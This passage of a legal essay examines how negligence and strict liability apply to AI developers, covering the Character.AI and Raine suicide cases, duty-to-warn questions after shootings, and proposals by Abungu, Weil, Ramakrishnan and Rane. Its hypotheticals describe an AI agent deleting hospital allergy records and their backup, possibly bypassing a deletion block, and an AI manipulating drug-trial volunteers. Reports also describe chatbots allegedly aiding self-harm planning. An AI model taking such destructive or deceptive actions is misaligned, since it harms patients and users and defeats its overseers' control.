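Conway also had to decide whether Character.AI was a product, since strict product liability does not apply to services. Courts generally do not treat ideas, words or images as products. She held that the app was a product to the extent that Garcia's claims arose from defects in its design, such as the lack of age checks or the chatbots' human mannerisms. Her ruling did not extend to claims about the ideas expressed in the conversations. This distinction helps plaintiffs prove foreseeability, because it is much easier to show that a company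 could foresee danger from a feature than that it could foresee a particular message.

The defendants had also argued that the US Constitution's protection of free speech barred the whole case. Conway was "not prepared" to hold at that stage that the model's output was speech. She dismissed one claim, that the defendants had intentionally inflicted emotional distress on Garcia, partly because any outrageous conduct had been directed at Garcia's son.

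The parties agreed to settle on 7 January 2026. The court dismissed the case and gave them 90 days to finalise the agreement or show good cause to reopen the case, according to JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* (2026). Google and Character.AI also settled suits by families in Colorado, New York and Texas. The Associated Press (2026) reported that the court documents did not disclose the terms.

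No jury considered what the founders had foreseen, and Conway's order does not bind other courts. The law professor Eric Goldman warned in *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed* that early victories like Garcia's might give plaintiffs false hope about how such cases will end.

### Raine v. OpenAI

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, died by suicide on 11 April 2025 after months of conversations with ChatGPT. His parents sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, that August. The *First Amended Complaint*, written by their lawyers at Edelson PC, alleges negligence and strict liability.

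According to the complaint, Altman learned that Google would present a new model on 14 May 2024 and moved the launch of GPT-4o, the model Raine later used, to 13 May. The lawyers allege, citing press reports, that OpenAI compressed months of planned safety evaluation into one week. They also allege that Altman personally overruled staff who wanted more time for red teaming, in which testers look for ways to make a system cause harm. They quote an unnamed employee as saying, "We basically failed at the process."

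A short test isn't necessarily careless. The family would have to show that better testing would have revealed the danger and that a reasonable company would then have acted on it. Their most useful allegation is therefore about the kind of test OpenAI used.

The lawyers rely on a safety report that OpenAI published with GPT-5 in August 2025. They infer from it that OpenAI had tested GPT-4o almost entirely with single questions, recording one answer to each. Raine's conversations, by contrast, ran to hundreds of messages a day. On requests for self-harm instructions, the model scored 100% in the single-question tests. When OpenAI later tested it in conversations of several turns, it scored 73.5%, failing about one time in four.

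If this inference is right, OpenAI had tested the model under conditions quite unlike those in which people used it. Testing longer conversations required no new science, so the family could argue that OpenAI should have done it even under Choi's fairly lenient standard, which requires developers to use established techniques. *Borel* would also support the family, because it required asbestos makers to test in proportion to the danger. OpenAI could reply that the later test may have been harder in other ways, so the two scores are not directly comparable.

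The complaint also quotes OpenAI's rules for its models. In a revision published in February 2025, two months before Raine died, OpenAI warned that the assistant "might cause harm by simply following user or developer instructions" and gave self-harm instructions as an example. OpenAI thus predicted almost exactly the type of harm the family alleges. The family's lawyers say that the same revision took suicide and self-harm off the list of prohibited content and told the model to take extra care with those topics. OpenAI still forbade the model to encourage or enable self-harm. It could argue that ending a conversation with someone in distress is also dangerous, which would make this a dispute about breach rather than foreseeability.

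In its November 2025 answer, OpenAI denied that ChatGPT had caused the death and said that the chatbot had directed Raine to seek help more than 100 times. It added that he had described suicidal thoughts that began several years before he used ChatGPT, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen's Death by Suicide* (2025). OpenAI also maintains that it tested GPT-4o thoroughly before release. PC Gamer's *OpenAI says teen's misuse of ChatGPT is to blame for his suicide* reports that the company pleaded "unforeseeable use" and noted that its terms of use prohibit using ChatGPT for suicide or self-harm.

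In its strict liability claim, the family argues that ChatGPT failed to perform as safely as an ordinary customer would expect, a theory that *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* (2026) also describes. California applies that test only to uses that the maker intended or could reasonably foresee, so the defense that the use was unforeseeable is relevant to this claim.

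But some of OpenAI's other defences weaken the plea. A company that prohibits a use has evidently thought of it, much as the employer's rule against gasoline in *United Novelty* showed that it expected workers to use gasoline. The 100 messages urging Raine to seek help are good evidence that OpenAI took some care, but also that it expected suicidal people to confide in ChatGPT. Its denial of causation does not have this drawback, because it could succeed even if the jury found the death entirely foreseeable.

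Some of the family's best evidence appeared after April 2025, including the 73.5% score and an August 2025 post in which OpenAI wrote that its safeguards can become less reliable in long conversations. This is a problem for the family because a jury must judge OpenAI by what it knew, or should have known, while Raine was still using the product. But the post also said that OpenAI had learned about the safeguard problem "over time", and the family can use discovery to try to find out when.

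Much of the time since has gone to procedure. On 3 February 2026, Judge Stephen Murphy's *Order Re: Petition for Coordination* (2026) grouped *Raine* with other suits against OpenAI from several California counties so that one judge could manage them. The order paused all 12 cases until the courts had assigned that judge, according to MLex's *OpenAI wrongful death lawsuits coordinated in California state court* (2026). Tech Justice Law, which represents some of the plaintiffs, says in its *Case Update* that the San Francisco court will handle the cases.

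Lawyers were still adding suits in October 2026, and no ruling on foreseeability in *Raine* appears to have been published by early December. A federal court could rule on that question first. In April, a federal judge refused to pause a separate wrongful death suit over two deaths, according to Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted* (2026).

### The shootings and the duty to warn

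A company that learns that a user may be about to hurt somebody faces a different problem. The leading US case is *Tarasoff v. Regents of the University of California* (1976). Prosenjit Poddar told a psychologist at a university hospital that he intended to kill a woman. He did not name her, but the psychologist could easily have identified her as Tatiana Tarasoff. The campus police detained Poddar at the psychologist's request but soon released him. Nobody warned Tarasoff or her parents, and he killed her.

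The Supreme Court of California held that therapists must take reasonable care to protect the intended victim once they determine, or by the standards of their profession should determine, that a patient presents a serious danger of violence. They might have to warn the victim, call the police or take some other step. The therapists objected that nobody can predict violence reliably. The court answered that the law required only ordinary professional skill, and that these therapists, according to the complaint, had predicted the killing.

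The *Tarasoff* rule rests on the special relationship between therapist and patient, and OpenAI can argue that it has no such relationship with its users. In *Thompson v. County of Alameda* (1980), the same court refused to require a warning about a young offender who had threatened to kill an unspecified child in his neighbourhood and did so after his release. The judges thought that warning so many people would have achieved little. A Florida appeals court refused to adopt *Tarasoff* at all in 1991.

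In April 2025 a gunman killed two people at Florida State University. *It's Time to Hold AI Companies Liable* (Meyer, 2026), an opinion article by a former US government technologist, says he exchanged messages with ChatGPT until minutes before the attack. According to the article, he wrote about how many deaths a school shooting needed to attract national coverage, and ChatGPT offered to help recommend a firearm or ammunition. A woman has sued, alleging that ChatGPT encouraged the attack. OpenAI has asked a federal court in Florida to dismiss her suit, arguing that it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*.

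This is a strong argument against a failure-to-warn claim. The possible victims included anyone on campus, and Florida's courts are less receptive to such claims than California's. If no employee saw the messages, the plaintiff would have to show that reasonable monitoring would have alerted someone to them in time.

The argument is weaker against a claim that OpenAI carelessly built a product that helps people plan shootings. Under *McCain*, the plaintiff can establish a duty by showing that releasing such a product created a general risk, even if OpenAI knew nothing about this man. The court might still decide that his crime broke the chain of causation and relieves OpenAI of liability, but only if the crime was unforeseeable, and the general risk is relevant to that question too.

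OpenAI reportedly knew more before the early 2026 shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, in which the attacker allegedly killed eight people. According to Meyer, the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI's systems had flagged the account and that alarmed staff had recommended intervening, but that the company decided against it. This is a secondhand summary of a newspaper's findings, and no court has tested them in the form Meyer gives.

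If the report is accurate, OpenAI could not use its Florida argument in the same form, because people at the company had made a prediction about one particular user, as the therapists in *Tarasoff* had about Poddar. There would still be no identifiable victim unless the messages pointed to a school or a person. Under *Thompson*, that would be a serious objection to any duty to warn potential victims. It matters less for a call to the police, who need the dangerous person's identity more than the victim's.

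Canadian courts don't have to follow either decision. They require a sufficiently close relationship between the parties as well as foreseeable harm. In *Smith v. Jones* (1999), the Supreme Court of Canada allowed a psychiatrist to break confidence because of a clear, serious and imminent danger to an identifiable person or group. The pupils of one school could be such a group. The ruling permitted disclosure but didn't require it, so it would help OpenAI justify calling the police more than it would help a victim sue the company for not calling them.

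A stalking case from April 2026 is closer to *Tarasoff* than either shooting case is. A woman sued OpenAI in San Francisco, saying she was in immediate danger from a former boyfriend who would use ChatGPT to plan violence. OpenAI said it first learned of the situation the day before she sued and suspended his account immediately. Her lawyer said the company had refused to act for months. The judge kept the account blocked and ordered OpenAI to give her lawyers the man's chat logs, according to Bloomberg Law's *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says*. This emergency order decided nothing about negligence. But if the man regained access and ChatGPT then helped him attack her, OpenAI could hardly say it had not known who was at risk.

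### Harm in total and harm to one user

In October 2025 OpenAI estimated that about 0.15% of the people who use ChatGPT in a given week have conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. ChatGPT had about 800 million weekly users at the time, so that is about 1.2 million people a week.

Altman had given a related estimate in September. Edelson PC quotes him as saying that "about 1,500 people a week" had probably discussed suicide with ChatGPT and still died. He based this on the number of suicides worldwide and the share of the world's population that uses ChatGPT, not on users' records. The figure does not imply that ChatGPT caused any of the deaths.

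The two estimates show why OpenAI can foresee that some of its users will die but not which ones. Even if all 1,500 had shown explicit signs that week, they would be only one in 800 of the 1.2 million users who did. If OpenAI predicted that a particular one of those users would die within the week, it would almost always be wrong.

The total is far more predictable. Suppose only one in every 1,000 of those deaths would not have happened without ChatGPT's replies. That would be an average of 1.5 deaths a week, or 78 a year. The chance of at least one in any week would be more than three in four, and at least one over a year would be almost certain.

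Each kind of knowledge supports different precautions. To illustrate with the Hand formula, suppose a death counts as a loss of $10 million, each precaution below would prevent 5% of the deaths in the group it covers, and ChatGPT's conduct contributes to all of them. Suppose also that a user who has told ChatGPT a date and a method has a one in 50 chance of dying that week.

| User | Chance of death in the week | Loss avoided per user | Precautions that cost less than this |
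|---|---|---|---|
| Average user | 1 in 533,000 | $0.94 | Training the model to behave safely in long conversations (an eighth of a cent) |
| User showing explicit signs | 1 in 800 | $625 | The same, plus review by a trained person ($50) |
| User who has given a date and a method | 1 in 50 | $10,000 | The same, plus a call to family or emergency services ($2,000) |

The $2,000 includes the harm calls would do to people in no danger, such as a police visit or a family discovering something private. Calling about everyone who showed explicit signs would mean 1.2 million calls a week, nearly all about people who would have survived without one. Those calls would cost more than they save, but calls about the last group are worth making because the company knows something about the individual.

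In this example, safer training costs $1 million a week, or about an eighth of a cent for each of 800 million users, and the company can justify it without knowing anything about individual users. The same is true of tests with long conversations and of age checks. *Cabral*, the California case about the parked truck, supports this reasoning because the driver did not have to foresee which car would leave the freeway.

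Assuming that ChatGPT contributes to every death favors plaintiffs. The law doesn't generally require a company to rescue people from dangers it did nothing to create, so only deaths to which the product contributes should count. If ChatGPT contributed to one death in 100, the avoided losses would fall to about a cent, $6.25 and $100. The training would still be worth its cost, but review by a trained person would be worth it only for users who had given a date and a method, and the calls would not be worth it for anyone. Because so much depends on whether the product contributed, the parties in *Raine* disagree about how to describe the problem. Edelson PC complains that Altman speaks of a need to "save" suicidal users, while the firm alleges that ChatGPT helped Raine plan his death.

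Raine's family relies on both kinds of knowledge. The complaint alleges that OpenAI's moderation system flagged 377 of his messages for self-harm, 23 of them with more than 90% confidence, and that ChatGPT's memory had recorded his age. The weekly number of flagged messages allegedly rose from two or three in December 2024 to more than 20 in April 2025. If the family proves this, they can argue that OpenAI should have taken one of the more expensive precautions, such as having a person review the conversations. The complaint concedes that the system gave the last photograph he sent, which showed his preparations, a self-harm score of 0%. OpenAI could use that score to argue that its software could not reliably recognise an emergency, but the score also supports the family's claim that the safeguards were defective.

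The family of Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old who also died by suicide, would probably have to rely more on the general risk. Tech Justice Law (2026), which filed their suit in October, says he had no history of mental health problems and that ChatGPT led him, unprompted, into conversations that convinced him life was suffering. If his messages gave little sign of danger until late, OpenAI could say it had no reason to single him out. The family could answer that some of the very many teenagers who used the product were bound to be vulnerable, and that it should have been safe for them without anyone having to identify them first.

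A company can limit what it knows about individual users by monitoring them less, but it can still foresee roughly how many will die by suicide, because anyone can estimate that from the suicide rate and the number of users. Developers with very large audiences therefore get less protection from ignorance than they might expect, at least against claims about design. When a harm has no known background rate, such as a new kind of delusion that only chatbots cause, outsiders cannot make this estimate, and the company's own research matters much more.

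### What the states allege OpenAI knew

On 14 October 2026, the attorneys general of eight states filed separate but coordinated suits against OpenAI. They mainly allege that the company called its products safe when they were harmful, according to *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026).

The states allege that whistleblowers and other insiders had given OpenAI reason to know of the dangers, and that it kept releasing new models without enough safety testing. They also cite as evidence what OpenAI has admitted about the Hugging Face incident, although that incident did not harm them. Iowa brings a separate claim over the testing of autonomous agents.

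These are allegations, and many resemble the states' recently settled claims against Meta. Because the main charge is deception, the states can use internal warnings the way the climate plaintiffs use Exxon's projections, to contrast what the company knew with what it told the public. For that purpose, it matters little whether OpenAI could have identified any of the users who were later hurt.

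## Proposals for courts when an AI's behaviour was unpredictable

The families suing over ChatGPT can point to earlier warnings about roughly the harm they allege. A victim has a harder case if an AI system did something that nobody had predicted. Legal scholars raised this concern years before ChatGPT, and Abungu finds it in articles by Ryan Calo (2015), Matthew Scherer (2016) and several others. In 2018 Yavar Bathaee asked how a court could expect a reasonable person to foresee what a system's own builders could not. Scherer proposed strict liability as the normal rule for any AI system that a dedicated government agency had not certified as safe. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026) still expects unpredictability to make negligence hard to prove, but warns against assuming that developers can predict a model's benefits accurately but cannot predict its harms at all.

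Abungu, Ramakrishnan, Rane and the law professor Gabriel Weil have each proposed a different way for courts to handle cases in which an AI's behaviour was unpredictable.

### An agent that deletes hospital records

Suppose a hospital uses an AI agent to merge duplicate patient records. One night the disk fills up, and the agent permanently deletes a set of allergy records and their backup to make room. The next day a nurse gives penicillin to a patient whose allergy no longer appears on the system, and the patient suffers brain damage. The developer had run 20,000 test tasks without seeing the agent delete anything it shouldn't.

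If customers give the agent 10 million tasks a year, 20,000 tests without such a deletion are still consistent with up to about 1,500 deletions a year. If the true figure is 50 and the average loss is $400,000, the losses total $20 million a year. The developer could have prevented nearly all of them for $3 million a year by requiring a person to approve any permanent deletion.

Under the Hand formula, leaving out the approval step was a breach if a reasonable developer would have expected eight or more deletions a year. It was therefore a breach if the developer had forecast all 50, but not if it reasonably expected only two, because the expected loss was then only $800,000.

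### Unpredictability as the developer's choice

Abungu argues that AI systems are opaque because of choices developers make, not by nature. In an example Abungu takes from Andrew Selbst and colleagues, an engineer designing a coffee machine specifies that water and beans go in and coffee comes out, but ignores where the beans come from. AI developers also choose what to leave out. They could build simpler models whose workings people can follow, such as decision trees, but they prefer large neural networks because these are more accurate. In reinforcement learning, they decide what earns a reward and let the model find its own way to earn it, without specifying what it will do in every situation. Abungu thinks it would be unfair to let developers make these choices and then avoid liability by pleading that the result was unpredictable.

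The proposed reform covers only the duty of care in personal injury cases. Courts in some states, such as New York, examine the particular facts closely when deciding whether a duty exists. There, the developer might get the patient's case dismissed early by arguing that nobody could have anticipated this reaction to a full disk. Abungu would have the judge consider only whether the plaintiff suffered a personal injury through the misuse, malfunction or misalignment (acting against its makers' intentions) of the defendant's agent. Courts in Iowa and Nebraska already presume a duty but let policy reasons override it. Abungu would accept only extraordinary reasons, such as national security. The jury would still examine the particular facts when deciding breach and proximate cause.

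The argument about choice is weaker than it looks because a decision tree can't do the agent's job, so the developer had to choose between an opaque agent and no agent. Abungu nearly concedes this by calling the risks of these design choices inseparable from their benefits. The argument shows that developers should answer for the decision to build such systems, but not that they could have foreseen a particular failure, although a duty this general doesn't require that.

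*Acting with AI* (2026) raises the more practical objection that foreseeing harm in general may establish a duty but does not help a court divide the fault among several parties. The developer would blame the hospital for giving the agent permission to delete backups. The hospital would answer that it bought the agent so that its staff would not have to supervise the work. Abungu's rule would keep the developer in the case, but it would not help the jury settle that argument.

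Under this proposal, a better forecast can affect whether a court finds a breach but not whether it finds a duty, because the patient meets the test for duty either way. On breach, the difference between two expected deletions and 50 may decide the case.

### Strict liability for frontier AI

Weil, in *Your AI Breaks It?*, argues that courts examine too little of what a defendant did. If the driver of a large SUV hits someone, a court considers whether the driver was speeding, texting or drunk, but not whether the driver needed such a big vehicle or should have made the trip. Weil expects courts to check similarly whether AI developers took the standard precautions, but not whether they should have released a poorly understood system. In a July 2026 manuscript that Ramakrishnan quotes, Weil writes that negligence has "no purchase" on behaviour that current science can neither predict nor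 prevent, because a court can't name a precaution that the developer should have taken.

He would therefore treat developing frontier AI like blasting with dynamite or keeping a tiger. People who do these things must pay for the foreseeable harm that results from the inherent danger, however careful they were. Foreseeability still limits their liability, but only in general terms. The patient would have to show that her injury came from the kind of danger that makes such systems abnormally risky, but not that anyone could have expected this deletion. The Future of Life Institute's *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (2026) presents a narrower version, a model bill that would make frontier developers strictly liable for catastrophic harm. One hospital's lost records would probably not qualify.

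Under strict liability, a better forecast doesn't change whether the developer pays, but it changes what the developer does beforehand. A developer that expects two deletions a year won't spend $3 million on approvals, and ends up owing $20 million. With an accurate forecast, it would pay for the approvals and save about $17 million. The judges in *Beshada* wanted to create this incentive to investigate.

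Ramakrishnan's main objection is that a developer receives only part of the benefit its model brings to society, so making it pay for all the harm would discourage useful releases. For example, if a developer had to pay whenever a patient died because its medical chatbot suggested a plausible but wrong diagnosis, it might make the chatbot refuse medical questions. The many people the chatbot would have helped would then lose out.

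Weil argues that governments should subsidise AI development that brings wider benefits. Ramakrishnan replies that a general subsidy would not solve the problem, because the developer would still pay for each bad answer and would still gain by refusing to answer. A subsidy would have to reward particular capabilities in particular circumstances, and he doubts that any legislature will soon create one. This reply is convincing for everyday services such as medical advice, but less so for abilities that few members of the public need, such as designing new pathogens.

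He also doubts that courts would adopt the rule without legislation. Courts have generally refused to apply it to companies that sell dangerous things, as opposed to the people who use them. A leading restatement of US tort law also excludes activities in common use, which may soon include developing powerful models.

### Harm larger than the company can pay for

Strict liability also works badly for catastrophes, because a company can't pay out more than it owns. In one of Ramakrishnan's examples, a developer with $5 billion in assets might cause $200 billion of harm and can choose among three safety programmes. The last two columns of the table follow from his figures.

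| Safety programme | Cost | Chance of catastrophe | Expected harm to society | Developer's cost plus expected payout under strict liability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | $10 million | 1% | $2 billion | $60 million |
| Advanced | $50 million | 0.5% | $1 billion | $75 million |
| Comprehensive | $200 million | 0.1% | $200 million | $205 million |

The comprehensive programme is by far the best for society, but the basic one is cheapest for the developer. Ramakrishnan argues that negligence gives the developer a better incentive, since a company that takes enough care may owe nothing. His figures support this if a jury would accept the advanced programme as reasonable care, because the developer would then choose it, $50 million being less than $60 million. But the Hand formula requires the comprehensive programme, and if the jury insisted on that, the developer would save money by staying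 with the basic one and risking bankruptcy.

Weil proposes that courts award punitive damages for near misses. In his example, an AI system running a drug trial struggles to recruit volunteers honestly and manipulates people into taking part, and some of them suffer severe side effects. The harm is limited, but the system has shown a tendency to deceive that could have led to something far worse, so Weil would make the developer pay for that larger risk too. If there are 1,000 near misses for every $200 billion catastrophe, the developer should pay $200 million for each near miss, which a $5 billion company can afford. If there are only ten, it should pay $20 billion for each, which is more than such a company could pay. Weil accepts that his proposal depends on near misses being common.

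Risk forecasts would matter a great deal to these damages, because a court would have to estimate the risk of a harm that never happened. In the hospital case, a mistake about which files were redundant would be little evidence of larger dangers. But if the agent had bypassed a block on deleting backups, the patient's lawyers could argue that it might bypass other safeguards too.

The US Constitution is a further obstacle. In *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003), the Supreme Court held that punitive damages of more than about nine times the compensation would rarely be lawful. If the patient's compensation is $5 million, the limit on punitive damages would be around $45 million, however large a catastrophe the incident foreshadowed.

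### The release as the careless act

Ramakrishnan thinks Weil describes negligence law too narrowly. If a developer releases a model despite a substantial risk that it will behave dangerously, a jury can find that the release itself was careless. In *Lance v. Wyeth* (2014), a case about a diet drug, the Supreme Court of Pennsylvania held that a company breaches its duty if it sells a drug that it knows, or should know, is too harmful for anyone to use. Ramakrishnan also quotes Lord Reid's opinion in the English case *Bolton v. Stone* (1951), where a cricket ball flew out of a ground and hit a woman in the road. Reid wrote that if people can't play cricket on a ground without creating a substantial risk, "it should not be played there at all".

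The cricket club won that case, however, because balls had very rarely been hit out of the ground. A court will not condemn an activity just because some risk remains, so the plaintiff has to show that the risk was large. A forecast is one of the few ways to show this for a new AI model.

Treating the release as the breach also solves a causation problem that Weil has raised. If the patient complains that the developer ran too few tests, she must show that more tests would have revealed the fault and changed the outcome. Even a careful developer that ran 20,000 tests would have missed this fault about nine times in ten. If the release was the breach, causation is simple, because the deletion would not have happened without it. But she would then have to persuade the jury that the developer should not have released the agent to anyone, and she will fail if it saves customers $500 million a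 year in staff time and causes $20 million of harm.

The missing approval step gives her a better argument. That step would have worked whatever the reason for the deletion, so the developer did not need to predict how the agent would fail. Many precautions for agents also work without such a prediction, including limits on what they can reach and backups they can't alter. Weil's point that there may be no precaution available applies better to a system that could defeat such controls than to an agent that tidies records.

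Some evidence may come from the agent's logs. *Operational Agency* (2026) points out that an AI system's internal risk assessments can supply the probability and the loss used in the Hand formula. If the agent had logged a 20% chance that the allergy records were still in use, the patient's lawyers would ask why the developer had not blocked deletions above a much lower risk threshold. The log would not show what the developer knew before the release. It might not accurately describe what led to the deletion either, since models can give persuasive explanations that do not match how they reached a result.

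Ramakrishnan found no developer that had answered a claim over its model's dangerous behaviour by pleading that the behaviour was impossible to predict or prevent. Developers have instead pleaded that they took reasonable precautions. (OpenAI's plea of "unforeseeable use" in *Raine* concerns what the user did.) He thinks a developer would invite punitive damages by admitting that it had released a dangerous model whose behaviour it could not control.

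This is useful evidence that the older worry was exaggerated, but the suits so far mostly concern harmful conversations, a danger developers had openly discussed. In a case like the hospital's, a developer might well argue that the AI's behaviour was unpredictable. A California statute passed in 2025 rules out one version of this defence, that the AI caused the harm autonomously, but defendants can still present evidence about foreseeability.

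### The malfunction doctrine

Proving carelessness can be slow and expensive, even when a model has behaved outrageously. Ramakrishnan would therefore let a plaintiff take her case to a jury by showing only that the model clearly malfunctioned. The jury could then find the developer negligent without expert evidence about its testing. Under a stronger version of the rule, the developer would lose unless it proved it had taken reasonable care.

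Courts have long allowed juries to infer negligence from certain accidents, under a doctrine called *res ipsa loquitur* ("the thing speaks for itself"). In the classic case, from 1863, a barrel of flour fell out of a warehouse onto a man in the street. Many US states have a similar rule for products that plainly malfunction. Ramakrishnan wants a malfunction rule within negligence law because product liability may not cover a model that escapes during internal use or one that a company gives away. He also worries that plaintiffs will struggle to find expert witnesses, since many people who understand these systems have worked for the leading developers or depend on them for access.

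Courts would need to decide what counts as a malfunction. Ramakrishnan suggests they could consider whether the behaviour would be a crime or an intentional tort if a person did it, whether it violated clear expectations of safety, or whether it went against the developer's specific intentions. Deleting a hospital's allergy records and their backup would probably qualify under any of these tests. Developers would not face a trial over every mistake, because a reasonable diagnosis that turned out to be wrong would not count as a malfunction.

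A developer could object that the inference of carelessness is unsound if the behaviour was unpredictable. A falling barrel is evidence of carelessness because careful people rarely drop barrels, but a deletion by an AI agent is evidence of it only to the extent that care would prevent such deletions. The table gives the chance that a deletion came from a careless developer's agent, assuming customers use all the agents equally.

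| Share of such deletions that care prevents | If half of the agents come from careless developers | If a fifth do |
|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 20% |
| Half | 67% | 33% |
| 90% | 91% | 71% |

A civil plaintiff usually has to show that carelessness was more likely than not. A malfunction is no evidence of carelessness if care makes no difference, but it is good evidence if care prevents 90% of these deletions, even when most developers are careful. Better forecasting would tend to move the industry down the table, because developers that can predict a failure can usually do more to prevent it. The doctrine is therefore easiest to defend for failures that careful developers have learned to anticipate.

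The patient's case would reach a jury whether or not the developer had made a forecast. If the developer had predicted 50 deletions a year, she would probably win and could ask for punitive damages. If the developer had predicted almost none, it could still argue that careful testing would have missed the fault, and it might succeed under the weaker version of the rule.

Ramakrishnan would also extend the duty of care to purely financial losses where the model's behaviour closely resembles a crime or an intentional tort, for example when a model used as a sales agent defrauds a customer. If the loss of the records had hurt nobody but had cost another organisation money, his proposal might help that organisation, while Abungu's would not.

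### Presumptions against developers that have not tested

Rane argues in *The Foreseeability Paradox* that people predict each other fairly well because they share biology, experiences and often a culture. Users therefore tend to treat a fluent AI system as if it thought like a person, and its mistakes surprise them. The hospital's staff could hardly have foreseen the deletion. The developer could more easily have foreseen it, given enough time and money, but Rane argues that the companies best able to foresee harm currently have the least incentive to try. Ramakrishnan shares this concern.

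Rane proposes that courts begin with presumptions that the developer has to rebut. These include that AI behaviour is less predictable than human behaviour, and that AI should not be used where its decisions have a significant chance of harming people. A developer could rebut them by publishing an analysis of the full scope of its model's behaviour, having independent testers try the model on a representative sample of real uses, and releasing data and code that let others check the results. Companies would also have to review any new use of a model that had passed such tests.

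Rane cites a suit over a fatal crash involving Tesla's Autopilot as evidence that juries resist blaming the human, but the jury in that case put about two-thirds of the fault on the driver and a third on Tesla. Tesla had argued that the driver should have stepped in, and the jury rejected the idea that the driver's mistake excused the company.

Under this proposal, courts would have difficulty deciding how much testing is enough. No developer can describe the full scope of a general-purpose model's behaviour. If courts took that condition literally, no developer could rebut the presumptions, and the rule would amount to strict liability. If they accepted any honest programme of published tests, the hospital agent's developer might satisfy them with its 20,000 clean runs, and the patient would again have to prove negligence in the ordinary way. A workable rule would need something in between,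 such as tests covering the tasks customers actually give the agent and a published estimate of the failures those tests could have missed.

Forecasting and publication both matter more under Rane's proposal than under the others. Rane would base responsibility on what each party knew about the system. If the developer had published its estimate of one deletion in every 200,000 tasks, the hospital could have kept a separate backup or refused the agent permission to delete, so some of the responsibility would move to the hospital. The developer would still have to explain why it had not added the approval step, since the patient never saw the estimate and could not have protected herself. If the developer had kept the estimate secret, it would have failed to rebut the presumptions and created strong evidence for the patient's case.

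### Objections to wider liability

Other critics object to expanding AI liability at all, or to doing it through the courts. In *How Should AI Liability Work?*, Dean Ball, who advised the White House on AI policy in 2025, compares today's advocates of AI liability to the tort reformers of earlier generations. He accepts that most mean well and that they have a point when they say liability could start a "race to the top" on safety. Vaccines show how such reforms can go wrong. Ramakrishnan thinks it likely that exposure to lawsuits, including strict product liability, drove some useful vaccines off the market or reduced their production. He quotes research by Nora Freeman Engstrom, who found that vaccine research flourished after Congress shielded manufacturers from liability.

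According to *The Case for AI Liability* (Weil, 2025), Kevin Frazier, a legal scholar at the University of Texas, argues that different liability rules in each state would stifle innovation and put smaller developers at a disadvantage. Frazier also considers it too early to rely on tort law, because the norms of AI development are still forming. That concern is reasonable for breach, because jurors have little settled practice on AI agents to compare a developer's conduct with.

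Weil's general answer is that liability slows a release only when the expected harm approaches the benefits, which is when society should want developers to slow down. But this assumes that a developer's profits reflect most of the good its model does, and Ramakrishnan's medical examples suggest that they often don't.

Many critics of strict liability would accept it for some AI systems. *Rethinking Robot Liability* (2026) rejects only applying it to all AI harms. In *Untangling AI Liability* (2026), Abraham and Sharkey would use negligence, product liability, strict liability or special legislation, depending on the application and the kind of harm. They also argue that how much liability is reasonable should depend partly on what insurance is available.

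In 2012 the Supreme Court of California refused to make manufacturers liable for other companies' parts, partly because it doubted that they could insure against "unknowable risks". The asbestos makers in *Beshada* had raised much the same objection. But an insurer can set a premium if a forecast predicts 50 deletions a year at $400,000 each. Each reliable forecast therefore weakens the case against wider liability for the failure it describes. Where no forecast exists, the victim most needs a rule like Weil's, and the developer will find it hardest to buy insurance.

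## The Meta verdicts and the use of internal research as evidence

Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, began hiring social scientists more than a decade ago to study how its services affect people. In March 2026, plaintiffs' lawyers showed some of the company's internal research to juries in New Mexico and Los Angeles, and Meta lost the two cases on consecutive days.

### The two trials

New Mexico's attorney general, Raúl Torrez, sued Meta in 2023 under the state's consumer protection law, not negligence law. He accused the company of enabling child sexual exploitation and misleading the public about safety. On 24 March, after a six-week trial, a Santa Fe jury ordered Meta to pay $375 million in civil penalties. The Next Web's *A jury just told Meta and YouTube their platforms are defective products* (2026) reports a penalty of $5,000 per violation, which implies 75,000 violations.

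To prove deception, Torrez had to show that Meta had knowingly misled people, not that it could have foreseen any particular child's injury. New Mexico's Supreme Court held in 1991 that a business misleads "knowingly" if reasonable diligence would have revealed that its statement was misleading, even if the business was unaware of this. Failing to investigate is therefore a poor defence to the deception claim, although it may help against penalties, which require a wilful violation.

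The plaintiff in the Los Angeles negligence case, a 20-year-old known in court as Kaley, started using YouTube at six and Instagram at nine. She said the apps had turned personal struggles into depression, suicidal thoughts and body dysmorphia, a distressing preoccupation with supposed flaws in one's appearance. On 25 March the jury found that negligence by Meta and Google's YouTube was a substantial factor in harming her, according to ABC News' *YouTube joins Meta in appealing jury verdict over users' social media addiction* (2026). The ABA Journal reports that jurors voted 10–2 that both companies knew their designs were dangerous and failed to warn users.

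| | Compensatory damages | Punitive damages | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta (70%) | $2.1 million | $2.1 million | $4.2 million |
| YouTube (30%) | $0.9 million | $0.9 million | $1.8 million |
| Both | $3 million | $3 million | $6 million |

Fox News (2026) reported during the trial that jurors approved punitive damages, which made up half the award, by nine votes to three. California requires at least nine votes for a civil verdict, so the jury could not have awarded them if one of the nine had voted the other way.

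Only the Los Angeles verdict concerns what the law of negligence treats as foreseeable, and a jury's verdict binds no other court. The New Mexico penalty was more than 60 times larger, but it concerned deception, and a company can reduce the risk of a deception claim by publishing its findings. Publishing them doesn't help much in a negligence case unless the company also addresses the danger.

### The research the jurors saw

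According to Eberly's *Meta's Court Losses Put AI Governance Under New Pressure*, which summarises a CNBC report on the trials, the jurors saw emails, presentations, survey results and research findings. Some of the research covered teenagers' harmful experiences on Instagram. In the best-known survey of this kind, from 2021, about one in eight Instagram users under 16 said they had received unwanted sexual advances in the previous week. Plaintiffs can use a result like this to prove that the company knew how common a danger was. In New Mexico, they could also compare it with Meta's public assurances.

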